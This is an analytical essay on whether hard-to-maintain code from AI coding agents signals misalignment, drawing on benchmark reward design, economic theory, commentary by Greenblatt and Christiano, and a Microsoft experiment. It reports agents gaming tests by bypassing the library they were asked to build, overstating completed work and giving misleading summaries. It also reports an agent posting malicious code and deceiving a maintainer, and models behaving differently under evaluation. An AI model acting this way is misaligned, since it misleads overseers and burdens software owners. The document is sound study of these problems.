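# Maintenance costs of code written by AI agents as evidence of subtle misalignment

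## Technical debt, coding agents and the tests that judge them

A coding agent is a language model that edits a repository (the files of a software project, with their history), runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little human help. Developers train and compare these agents largely by checking whether their code passes tests. The software's owners also need code that people can later read, correct and build on. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites older engineering literature that puts maintenance at 60 to 80% of software's lifetime cost. Code that passes its tests today but is hard to change next year would therefore cost its owners a lot, and the test results would not reveal the problem. Such code might also be a sign of misalignment, which here means a pattern of acting against what users or developers intend when the system could have acted otherwise.

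### Principal and interest

Technical debt is the extra future work that results from choosing a quicker or easier design or way of coding. The metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, whose team grew a program for managing cash investments from a prototype and rewrote the mature parts many times. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development, provided that the team soon pays it back with a rewrite. If nobody does, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham wrote that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, so a program can carry a lot of debt without having any bugs.

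In the vocabulary that grew out of the metaphor, the principal is the one-off cost of putting the code right, and the interest is the extra cost of each later change until somebody does so. A small example shows both. Suppose an online shop's code contains this function:

```python
def invoice_total(items):
    net = sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in items)
    return round(net * 1.20, 2)   # 20% sales tax
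```

Customers complain that quotes and refunds leave out the tax, and the shop asks an agent to fix both. The quick fix is to copy two lines of tax code from a third function into `quote_total` and `refund_total`. All three functions then return the right amounts. A year later the government exempts children's clothing, and a programmer has to find, change and check all three copies. If she misses the one in `refund_total`, the shop charges one tax and refunds another. The principal of this debt is perhaps half an hour's work to move the calculation into one shared function that the other three call. The interest is the extra searching and editing whenever the tax rules change, plus any errors from a missed copy. If the rules never change, there is no interest and the shortcut was a good choice.

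*Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies the term "technical debt" to more than first-time code and notes that not all the reasons for taking on debt are bad. The software writer Martin Fowler's essay *Technical Debt* sorts debts by whether the programmer took them on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Whether the choice was deliberate matters a good deal when the programmer is a machine, but inspecting the file can't settle it, because a programmer who never thought of a shared function leaves the same three copies as one who thought of it and pasted anyway.

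### Measuring a cost that has not yet arrived

Nobody can read interest off a file, because it depends on changes that no one has asked for yet. Engineers therefore use stand-ins.

The easiest method to apply is static analysis, which inspects source code automatically without running it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis tools on files as they stood before and after each AI-written commit (a saved set of changes): ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, Pylint for Python, and the security scanner Semgrep. They attributed a warning to a commit only if the warning was new and on a line the commit had changed. Many such warnings concern code smells, patterns such as duplicated code or silently catching every error, which tend to go with harder maintenance but need not be bugs. Other warnings identify actual bugs. In Intel's librealsense project,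 GitHub's assistant Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program broke when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. A raw count of warnings gives that bug the same weight as a minor style problem.

Complexity measures are based on the code's structure. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and the Maintainability Index combines that count with other properties into a single score. These measures can contradict a style checker. Chen and colleagues compared code from 20 models with human solutions to the same problems, counting only problems that the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the humans on Pylint, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index. For most of the models, the choice of score therefore determines whether their code or the human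 code appears more maintainable.

Neither kind of score would show much of a problem in the shop example, because each copy is short, tidy and simple. A duplication detector, which searches for repeated passages, would probably find the copies unless the agent had renamed the variables and reordered the steps.

A project's history offers evidence closer to real maintenance costs, because it shows which problems people fixed and which they left. Researchers can count corrective maintenance (later changes that fix faults) or measure how long known problems go unfixed. But heavily used code attracts more bug reports, so a high count of fixes may reflect popularity. A warning that stays in the code for two years may mark a problem that developers keep spending time working around, or it may be in a file that no one has needed to open.

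The ISO/IEC 25010 standard, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, defines maintainability as the degree to which people can modify software effectively without introducing defects or degrading its quality. Because the definition is about modification, the direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone make the same later change to two versions of the code and record the time and the errors. This takes far more work than running Pylint.

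### How an agent works through a task

An agent's work begins with a written request, such as a bug report or a chat message. A surrounding program called the harness puts the request into the model's input, along with a description of the available tools. The model then outputs an action, such as searching the repository for the word "tax", opening a file, replacing some lines or running the tests. The harness carries out the action, usually inside a container (an isolated computing environment), and adds the result to the model's input so that the model can produce the next action. This loop repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or spending.

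*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 tasks that practising engineers had written for large codebases. Depending on the model, agents took a median of 33 to 166 steps per run. The median request was 148 words long, while the median reference solution changed 471 lines. Requests that short must leave most of the design decisions to the agent.

When the agent finishes, the harness saves the differences between the edited files and the originals as a patch. In ordinary use, the patch becomes a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes that maintainers can review and merge into the project. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, grade the patch only by running tests, without review by a maintainer.

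### How the tests produce a score

Most of these benchmarks are modeled on *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that edited the project's tests. They then ran each pull request's tests with and without its solution. They kept a task only if at least one test failed without the solution and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

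The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, but cannot see the source of the tests. Once it has submitted a patch, a script restores the original code, adds the project's tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which already passed before the fix, check for regressions, and the median task has 51 of these. The model fails the task if any test in either group fails.

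*SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, writes the rule out formally. Let C′ be the codebase after the patch, let F and P be the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and let V(C′, u) equal 1 if test u passes on C′ and 0 if it fails. The score R is then

R = 1 if V(C′, u) = 1 for every test u in F ∪ P, and R = 0 otherwise.

The code affects this formula only through V, so any two patches with the same test results get the same score, even if one is much harder to maintain. In the shop example, a fail-to-pass test would check that a refund on two £10 items comes to £24, and a pass-to-pass test would check that invoices still add up. The pasted version and the shared function both score 1. Chen and colleagues likewise complain that, in one-shot benchmarks generally, a brittle, hard-coded fix and a clean one can pass the same test suite, and that the difference appears only when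 the code has to change again.

Tests can also fail sound work. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found that 25 of its 98 tasks included a test that relied on a name or file path that the description never gave and an agent could not have inferred. (Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks.) OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. A failed test is therefore not always the agent's fault, and some of the apparent skill on these benchmarks is the ability to guess the names the original developers chose.

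### The same score as a reward

A score used to rank finished models can also be used to train new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions in better-rewarded attempts more likely. For coding agents, the obvious reward is R. *CodeLift* (2026) describes training on this all-or-nothing reward as a standard method.

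The recipe gives a nearly correct patch no more reward than a hopeless one, so several groups have introduced graded rewards. *ExecCritic* (2026) shows the agent the outcome of one chosen test and lets it revise its patch. A patch that is invalid or tampers with the tests earns 0. Rewards above zero still depend on test results: 0.1 for failing the chosen test, 0.2 for passing it but failing the full suite, and 1.0 for passing everything, or 1.5 if the first version needed no revision.

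Some rewards measure more than whether code passes tests. *BoostAPR* (2026) subtracts a penalty for large edits, which discourages sprawling patches. The penalty would also discourage an agent from reorganising existing code to make the next change easier, so it could help or hurt maintainers. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists efficiency, security and readability among the objectives that a reward can cover. Evaluation is also expanding beyond tests. Pigott's graders include blocking criteria, which represent problems that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. Reinforcement learning does not require developers to reward only passing tests. Tests are popular because they are cheap, automatic and hard to dispute. The published methods do not show what the largest companies reward in their own training runs.

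A reward with no term for maintainability gives the same score to every patch that passes the tests. It does not by itself push a model toward bad code, and which passing patch the model writes depends on whatever else shaped the model.

### How much code agents write

By late 2026 agents were writing a very large amount of code, though no single figure measures it. GitHub, the main platform for hosting code, reported in October that more than 40% of September's pull requests had started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) relays the company's cautions that the figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and that it is a minimum, since it includes only agents GitHub could detect. Agent-started pull requests were also more likely to touch several files (87%, against 79% for the rest),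 which gives reviewers more to check.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million critical open-source repositories and reports that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that figure and notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.

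AI World also found that maintainers were rejecting a smaller share of these contributions than before, and took this as a hint that the quality was not necessarily lower. This is mildly reassuring, but maintainers decide whether to merge code before any technical debt in it has caused problems, and they may decide in a hurry. Liu and colleagues cite a compiler project at Anthropic in which the company's model Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They think people are unlikely to thoroughly review all the code that arrives at such a rate.

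This leaves two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether code written by agents costs more to change later than code people would have written for the same job. The second is whether any extra cost comes from misalignment, meaning that agents pursue a measurable proxy, such as passing tests, instead of the result their users wanted. Higher costs alone would not show misalignment, because agents might lack the skill to write code that is easier to change, might never have been asked to, or might be given different work from the people they are compared with.

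## How maintenance cost could be evidence of misalignment

Suppose that agents' code does turn out to cost more to change than human code written for the same job. The argument that this is a sign of misalignment runs as follows:

1. Training rewards an agent for passing the tests that exist at the time.
2. The reward leaves out what later changes to the code will cost.
3. Passing the tests and keeping later changes cheap sometimes compete for the same limited effort. Where they do, training strengthens whatever helps to pass the tests.
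4. The resulting habits persist after training, when the agent works for people who would rather have had the code that is cheaper to change.

The published training recipes mostly support the claims about what the reward covers. The claim about competing effort has the most theory behind it but is also the easiest to overstate. Two kinds of experiment test whether the habits persist. Some let agents see whether tests pass, and others train agents and then look for score-seeking. Even if every step of the argument is correct, "misalignment" is the right word only if the agent could have written better code.

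### Two patches with the same score

An agent can fix a bug with either of two patches, both of which pass every test. Patch A takes 1 hour to write, and each later change to that code takes 2 hours, while patch B takes 1.5 hours to write and 1.2 hours for each later change. After n later changes, patch A has taken 1 + 2n hours in total and patch B has taken 1.5 + 1.2n.

| Later changes | Patch A, total hours | Patch B, total hours |
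|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 21 | 13.5 |

B's extra half hour saves 0.8 hours at every later change, so a single change more than makes up for it. A is better only when people will probably never change the code again (strictly, when the expected number of later changes is below 0.625), as with a script that someone runs once and deletes.

Both patches score 1 under a reward that depends only on the tests. Many training algorithms compare each attempt with the average for the same task, so when every attempt scores 1, none becomes more likely. The agent will therefore keep whatever tendency it already has to write A or B.

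Now subtract 0.1 from the reward for each hour of work. A scores 0.9, B scores 0.85, and training makes A more likely. A time limit can also favor A. If every attempt ends after 75 minutes, the agent finishes A and scores 1, but runs out of time on B and scores 0. Real limits count steps or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) instead of minutes, with the same effect. In this example, training favors debt only because time is scarce.

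### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. When human programmers write code that passes tests, the code probably tends to be decent, since getting a hard test to pass usually requires understanding the code around it. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that this still holds for a model trained on the test results of a vast number of attempts.

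*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the law into four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, the measure M equals the true goal G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a patch 2 points above the mean on M is expected to be only 1 point above the mean on G. In the extremal kind, selection leads to unfamiliar cases where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. A model that can pass hard tests with little grasp of the surrounding code might be such a case. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. A coding agent that edits the tests does much the same. In the adversarial kind, another party with its own goals exploits the measure. The standard example is a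 bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

Only the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person doing the measuring. Chance or unfamiliar conditions could also cause test scores to diverge from maintainability without any misaligned agent, so Goodhart's law alone does not establish misalignment.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, applies the law to coding agents. It says that unit tests use few resources and are fairly robust, but cover "only a thin layer of intent". It also says that sustained training toward an imperfect measure inevitably leads to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure in a way that defeats its purpose. That claim is too strong for maintainability, because training erodes an unmeasured quality only if sacrificing it raises the score,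 and well-organised code can help an agent pass tests.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) presents an economic model of when rewarding one task harms another. In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time teaching creative thinking and writing so they can drill what the tests cover, and factory workers paid by the piece may neglect the machines.

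In the two-task version, the worker chooses an amount of effort t₁ for the measured task and t₂ for the unmeasured one, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂) but sees only t₁ plus some noise, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The worker puts more effort into the measured task until the cost of a little more equals α. When the noise is negligible, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate reduces to

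α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much a unit of measured work raises the cost of adding unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how fast that cost rises with unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The best rate is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If a unit of measured effort is worth 10, a unit of unmeasured effort is worth 12, and each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the employer should pay 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4. Paying the full 10 would get more measured work, but the worker would neglect the unmeasured work too much.

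The result depends on the sign of C₁₂. If the tasks are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier, the ratio is negative. At a ratio of −0.5, the best rate rises to 16, because paying for the measured task also gets more of the unmeasured one done.

In a harsher case, the unmeasured task is essential and time spent on one task is taken from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer then does best by paying a fixed wage with no incentive pay. This result relies on their assumption that people will willingly do a certain amount of work, and will divide it as the employer asks if no division pays them more.

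Their closest parallel to software is a worker who produces output with an asset, such as a machine, whose upkeep nobody can measure. If the employer owns the asset, and production and upkeep both matter enough, a fixed wage is again best. A contractor who owns the asset can safely be given strong incentives to produce, because the contractor bears the loss from any neglect. A coding agent is in the employee's position. Someone else owns the repository and pays for later changes, and the agent's reward for today's patch does not fall if those changes prove expensive.

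The parallel is loose in places, since a language model earns no wage and does not get tired. "Effort" has to stand for steps, tokens and the size of edits, or for what training has had the chance to teach. The kind of training task also matters. When the task is a single bug fix, tidying the surrounding code is just extra work. When the agent has to build on its own code for many steps, good structure makes later tests easier to pass, so a reward based only on tests could teach the agent to write maintainable code. If the parallel holds, agents trained on long series of changes should write code that is easier to maintain than agents trained on isolated fixes.

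### Four explanations for the same debt

According to the proxy explanation, agents work on what gets checked and neglect the rest. In the strongest form of this explanation, the agent can write patch B and has enough context to tell that the user would want it, but training has taught it to put its effort where a grader would notice. The agent doesn't need to represent a test or a grader internally, because a habit of stopping as soon as the tests pass would be enough to produce this behavior.

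The capability explanation is that agents cannot yet write more maintainable code. Designing for change means guessing which changes will come, and it can require keeping track of most of a large codebase. The consequences appear months or years later, which makes the skill hard to learn from examples. In the online shop whose tax rule ended up in three places, the agent may not have noticed that a shared function would work.

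According to the instruction explanation, nobody asked the agent for maintainable code or gave it the context needed to write it. Requests are often as brief as those in Pigott's tasks. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a task's true purpose may depend on offline discussions, a project's historical conventions or its maintainers' expectations, and much of this never reaches the agent. An agent may also have good reason to leave the surrounding code alone, because someone who asks for a bug fix may not want a reorganised module and could fairly accuse the agent of overstepping.

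The selection explanation attributes the difference to the tasks, projects and reviewers that agents get. People may give agents prototypes and repetitive work, or use them most in projects that were already hard to maintain. On this view, an agent and a human doing the same job in the same codebase would leave equally maintainable code. This explanation is a serious possibility when researchers compare existing code in public repositories, but much less likely when they assign the tasks themselves.

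| Explanation | The check changes | Someone asks for quality | The agent reports on its work | Models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Effort follows the new check, and unchecked qualities stay poor | Visible signs of quality improve more than costly design does | The agent leaves out shortcuts that it can identify when asked | Debt moves to whatever remains hard to check |
| Capability | Little changes until the agent gains skill | The agent spends more effort for little gain | The agent misses its own flaws even when asked | The gap shrinks, in unchecked qualities too |
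| Instruction | Code improves if the agent learns of the check and reads it as a request | Code improves a lot, especially with project context | The agent describes its shortcuts accurately | The gap lasts while requests stay vague, unless models infer more |
| Selection | The gap stays unless the mix of work changes | Agents and humans given the same request improve alike | Agents' reports are about as accurate as humans' | The gap moves with the work people assign |

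Real results will rarely match a single row of the table. If asking for quality makes the code much easier to change, lack of skill was not the main problem, but the proxy and instruction explanations both remain possible. A researcher could distinguish them by checking whether the agent also improves parts of the work that it has no reason to think anyone will inspect. Improvement over time is even harder to interpret, because companies change their graders while their models become more capable.

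The Qwen Team's results include one case where agents' behaviour changed when the checks on it changed. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored how agents reached their solutions, the share of tasks solved by cheating across three benchmarks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The proxy explanation predicts this pattern. However, the cheating involved looking up the original fix or tampering with tests, which is very different from writing code that is merely awkward to change.

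The proxy and capability explanations can also both be true. If training never rewarded maintainability, agents may never have learned how to write maintainable code. A narrow reward would then have caused the debt, but the agent's behaviour would not be misaligned by the definition used here, because it could not have acted otherwise. Separating the two explanations requires evidence that the agent can write the better patch, as well as evidence that it doesn't.

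Human programmers under deadlines also build up technical debt. Cunningham's account of it was about people, and a manager who counts closed tickets and never looks at the code should expect patch A from a human team. If technical debt alone were enough to call agents misaligned, many human software teams would be misaligned too. A fair comparison is with a human who has the same brief and time limit.

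### Greenblatt's case that current systems are misaligned

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems already behave as the proxy explanation would suggest, though mostly not in routine programming. He describes them as misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work, play down problems, stop early and claim to have finished. He calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking and blames it mainly on poor rewards for tasks that are hard to grade. He drew mainly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and he often ran them unattended on very hard tasks.

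Greenblatt says that the problems occur mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, that a program cannot easily check, or that are not straightforward software engineering. Fixing a bug to satisfy a test suite is about as straightforward and checkable as an agent's work gets, but the maintainability of the fix is hard to check, so technical debt could still be an example. Greenblatt suspects that agents may be lazy specifically on the parts of a task that a program could not grade.

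In one of his anecdotes, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. It did not add any of the interruption points, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its summary, the agent said it had kept the old functions deliberately, for backward compatibility. Anyone maintaining that code would have had two versions of most functions to keep consistent.

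When Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. Agents were typically just as honest when he asked whether they had completed their instructions. This fits the proxy explanation better than a pure lack of skill, since the agent could evidently recognise the omission. It is not conclusive, because an omission is easier to notice when someone asks about it directly. He describes the episode as a mix of alignment and capability problems, and is similarly unsure about many of his other examples.

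Greenblatt found that asking for better work had mixed results. Opus 4.5 often ignored instructions to be thorough. A compulsory checklist and a second agent as reviewer helped but made the work slower and more bloated, and with Opus 4.6 a very thorough checklist did more harm than good. Where the problems were worst, prompts and reviews he tailored to them resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. If the agents did poor work simply because their instructions didn't ask for better, one would expect a larger improvement. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be much reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone, but he thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check.

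In the comments, an employee of an AI company accepted Greenblatt's specific observations but thought the essay left out the good news. The commenter wrote that current systems do not scheme, do not strategically seek power or cover up their mistakes, do not model the training process in order to game it, and generally admit to errors when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the point about admitting errors. He was less sure about cover-ups, and he thought that some OpenAI models, perhaps only older ones, had gamed their training with moderate competence. Another commenter argued that the problems are partly about alignment and partly about capability, and that companies have commercial reasons to fix them. Someone else observed that employees of large organisations also hide mistakes for a similar reason, since seeming competent gets people hired and promoted.

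In the comment most relevant to maintenance, a programmer who used Opus 4.6 said the model would identify the right solution to an architectural problem, reject it as too much work and apply a superficial fix instead. When the programmer made it undo that fix, it implemented the right solution, usually in less time than the superficial fix had taken. If this is typical, it is hard to reconcile with the capability explanation. It also differs from the two-patch example, where the agent at least saves time by writing A. A model that learned to take shortcuts where they saved effort could keep taking them where they don't. However, the comment is one user's recollection, and nobody timed the two fixes under controlled conditions.

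### Christiano's warning about high scores

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a much graver warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years. In Field's paraphrase, he and Geoffrey Hinton argued that training gives AI systems an incentive to score well on a task instead of teaching them to help people, and that increasingly complex systems are learning to game the grading.

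Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control and people would be powerless to stop them. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him putting the chance at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview days later, published by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

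If the proxy explanation is right, hidden maintenance costs are a low-stakes case of the mechanism that worries Christiano, in which training for a score produces behaviour that serves the score. They would add very little to the case for the rest of the path to a takeover, because an agent that writes the same tax rule in three places isn't deceiving anyone. Christiano's own example from the lectures was far more alarming. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, hid the evidence, and used a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that its request was reasonable.

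Another of his remarks affects how researchers should test the four explanations. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said in a lecture that systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. An agent that recognised a maintainability study might write better code for it than for ordinary users, and the study would then underestimate the debt.

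### Why debt would not establish scheming

A scheming AI behaves well in training and tests because it expects this to help it gain power later, for goals of its own. A tendency to write patch A doesn't imply scheming. Training reinforces actions, and quite different internal processes can produce the same action. The agent might write the same patch out of a habit of stopping once the tests pass, a calculation about what the grader will accept, or a long-term plan. It also doesn't need a long-term goal to benefit from patch A, because it gets the full benefit when it is scored, so neglecting next year's maintenance costs looks more like short-sightedness than planning.

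A schemer might even write better code than other agents. Greenblatt argues that it would game its training while trying to look as good as possible everywhere else, and widespread sloppiness in users' repositories would damage its reputation without helping it. It might plant a hidden weakness in a file that mattered to its plans, but an average over duplicated functions and ignored errors would not reveal that. Researchers would need to look for rare, well-concealed flaws that are useful to the schemer.

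He thinks the behaviour he saw comes from a jumble of learned drives and rules of thumb rather than from coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. He calls a future in which very capable systems produce poor work that looks good "Slopolis", and one in which they clearly and often scheme "Schemeria". He considers Slopolis more likely around the time that AI research becomes fully automated.

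The two futures could still have a common cause. Companies prefer training methods that produce models that behave well in actual use. Greenblatt argues that if a method also rewards cheating during training, this preference favours models that cheat in training and hide the tendency elsewhere, including schemers. Visible debt could therefore fall because developers had fixed the reward, or only because they had selected models whose shortcuts are harder to see.

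## Experiments that let agents see whether tests pass

According to the proxy explanation, agents put their effort into whatever is checked. A direct way to test this is to give two groups of agents the same task, let only one group see test results while it works, and then inspect something the tests cannot check. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran this experiment at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*, using a task where the tests could not check what the user had asked for.

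### A working table with an unused library

Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages, includes a data table that lets people sort and select rows, resize columns, and move between cells with the arrow keys. Microsoft wrote the table for React, a framework for building web pages. The researchers asked agents to rebuild it for Angular, a rival framework, as a library that other programmers could install in their own applications. The original code served as the specification, so the agents could look up any detail of how the table should behave.

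The 222 tests operate a browser, so they need a demo, a set of sample pages that display the library's table. They click and type in the demo and check that the table responds as the original does. The sorting code belongs in the library, and the demo should call it. If an agent writes that code into the demo instead, the rows still sort and the tests pass, but another team that installs the library may get a table that doesn't sort.

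The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did three runs in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests but could check their work however they liked. In the other two, they could run the tests as often as they wanted and see each test's name and result, but not its source. One of these two conditions used guarded instructions, which described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The other used looser instructions, which omitted that warning and some other guidance, and told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required. In all 18 runs, the task description called for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out monolithic demos.

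The researchers then audited four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. The table below gives each run's score out of 222 and the number of parts that were unused or absent. Each condition has 12 parts, four from each of its three runs.

| Access to tests | Claude Opus 4.7, scores | Parts unused or absent | GPT-5.5, scores | Parts unused or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
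| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 12 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 12 |
| Guarded instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 12 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 of 12 |
| Looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 4 of 12 | 222, 221, 221 | 10 of 12 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in 7 of the 12 at least one required part of the library was unused or absent, and these runs could not be identified from their scores.

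For each part, the audit checked whether the library had code that does the job and whether the demo called that code. In 12 cases the library had its own version, but the demo used a copy instead. In 8 cases the library had no version, or only code that draws the controls on the screen.

Reading code can mislead, so the researchers also disabled parts of the libraries. They replaced the method that does the work with one that does nothing, changed nothing else, and reran the relevant tests. One GPT-5.5 run and one Claude run had both passed all 29 resizing tests. When the researchers disabled the resizing code in each library, the Claude run passed only 17, while the GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29 because its demo had never called that code. Disabling any of the 12 ignored parts made no tests fail, whereas disabling any of the three actively used parts chosen for comparison made some fail.

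This is the same kind of technical debt as in the online shop, but in one way it is worse. If a programmer fixes a sorting bug in the library, the demo will not change, and if they break the library, the tests will not catch it because they run the other copy. Ma and colleagues did not have anyone modify the code later, so the amount of extra maintenance work is unknown.

When Claude had access to the tests, it left out files that a maintainer would want. Without access, it wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests in each run and always included the packaging file that lets other people install the library. In its six runs with access, it wrote no unit tests and no packaging file, even in the four where the demo used the library throughout.

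### How much the table experiment shows

If the seven affected runs had fallen at random among the 18, all seven would have landed in the group with tests about one time in 40. The difference is therefore probably real, but access to test results may not have caused it. Agents with access to the tests had to build a demo to run them. For the six runs without access, the researchers built the demos afterwards and designed them to call the library, so these agents had little chance to put code in the wrong place. The audit also passed one Claude library that had no code of its own for the arrow keys. Ma and colleagues reply that any competent developer of interface components builds a demo anyway. That may be true, but a further condition with a compulsory demo and no test results would better show whether the test results caused the difference.

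The same doubt applies to the run that never used the tests. Under the guarded instructions, one GPT-5.5 agent opened the test tool's help page once, never ran the tests, and finished in about nine minutes. It delivered a proper library, which passed 161 tests once the researchers had built a demo for it. Ma and colleagues infer that the problem comes from using the tests, not just from having them available. But this agent hadn't built a demo either, so the library was the only place it could put its sorting code.

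Lack of capability is a poor explanation for Claude's failures. Under the guarded instructions, all three of its runs produced a library that passed every test and that the demo really used. Under the looser instructions, two of three runs did not. Claude could have acted otherwise in those two runs, so they fit the definition of misalignment used here. GPT-5.5 left parts unused or absent in all five runs in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. That is a higher failure rate but weaker evidence of misalignment, because GPT-5.5 never produced a library that passed more than 173 tests and may have been unable to meet both requirements at once.

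The agents were not short of time either, since no run hit a limit on time or tokens. Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes with the tests, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them. In the example of the two patches, training favoured debt because time was scarce. Here the agents neglected the library without that pressure, which suggests a habit more than a trade-off.

The explanation that agents were never asked for reusable code also fails, because the task description explicitly asked every agent for a reusable library. The wording of the instructions may still have mattered, since Claude left out parts of the library only under the looser instructions. The way a request presents its tests may matter as much as whether it mentions quality. But there were only three runs with each set of instructions, and the wording differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

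### Whether this counts as reward hacking

Ma and colleagues call the behaviour "building to the test" and distinguish it from reward hacking, which they say exploits a measure that is wrong or leaky. They argue that their tests had neither flaw. A correct library passes all 222 tests, the agents could not read the test code, and no instruction set passing the tests as the goal.

This distinction is hard to maintain. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library directory. The tests were meant to show that a library behaved like the original, so scoring well without writing a library defeats their purpose. The tests accurately measure how the table behaves, but they can't detect where the code for that behaviour is, which is a loophole whether or not anyone can read their source.

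Such a broad definition also covers innocent mistakes, since an agent that misunderstood what a library is would also have scored 221. Ma and colleagues say that an agent is gaming the tests if it knows that a demo should use the library and moves the code anyway, and is incompetent if it doesn't know. They lean towards gaming, partly because of what the agents wrote while working. One GPT-5.5 agent, for instance, planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". But a Claude agent that was looking for "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests still delivered a complete library that its demo used. Such remarks are therefore weak evidence of what an agent will deliver, and even weaker evidence of its reasons for doing so.

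The narrower term is useful in practice. These agents did not tamper with tests or store their answers, and the tables they built worked. A monitor that looks for cheating would probably have found nothing, and a reviewer would have had to think to check whether the demo called the library.

### Visible tests and hidden ones

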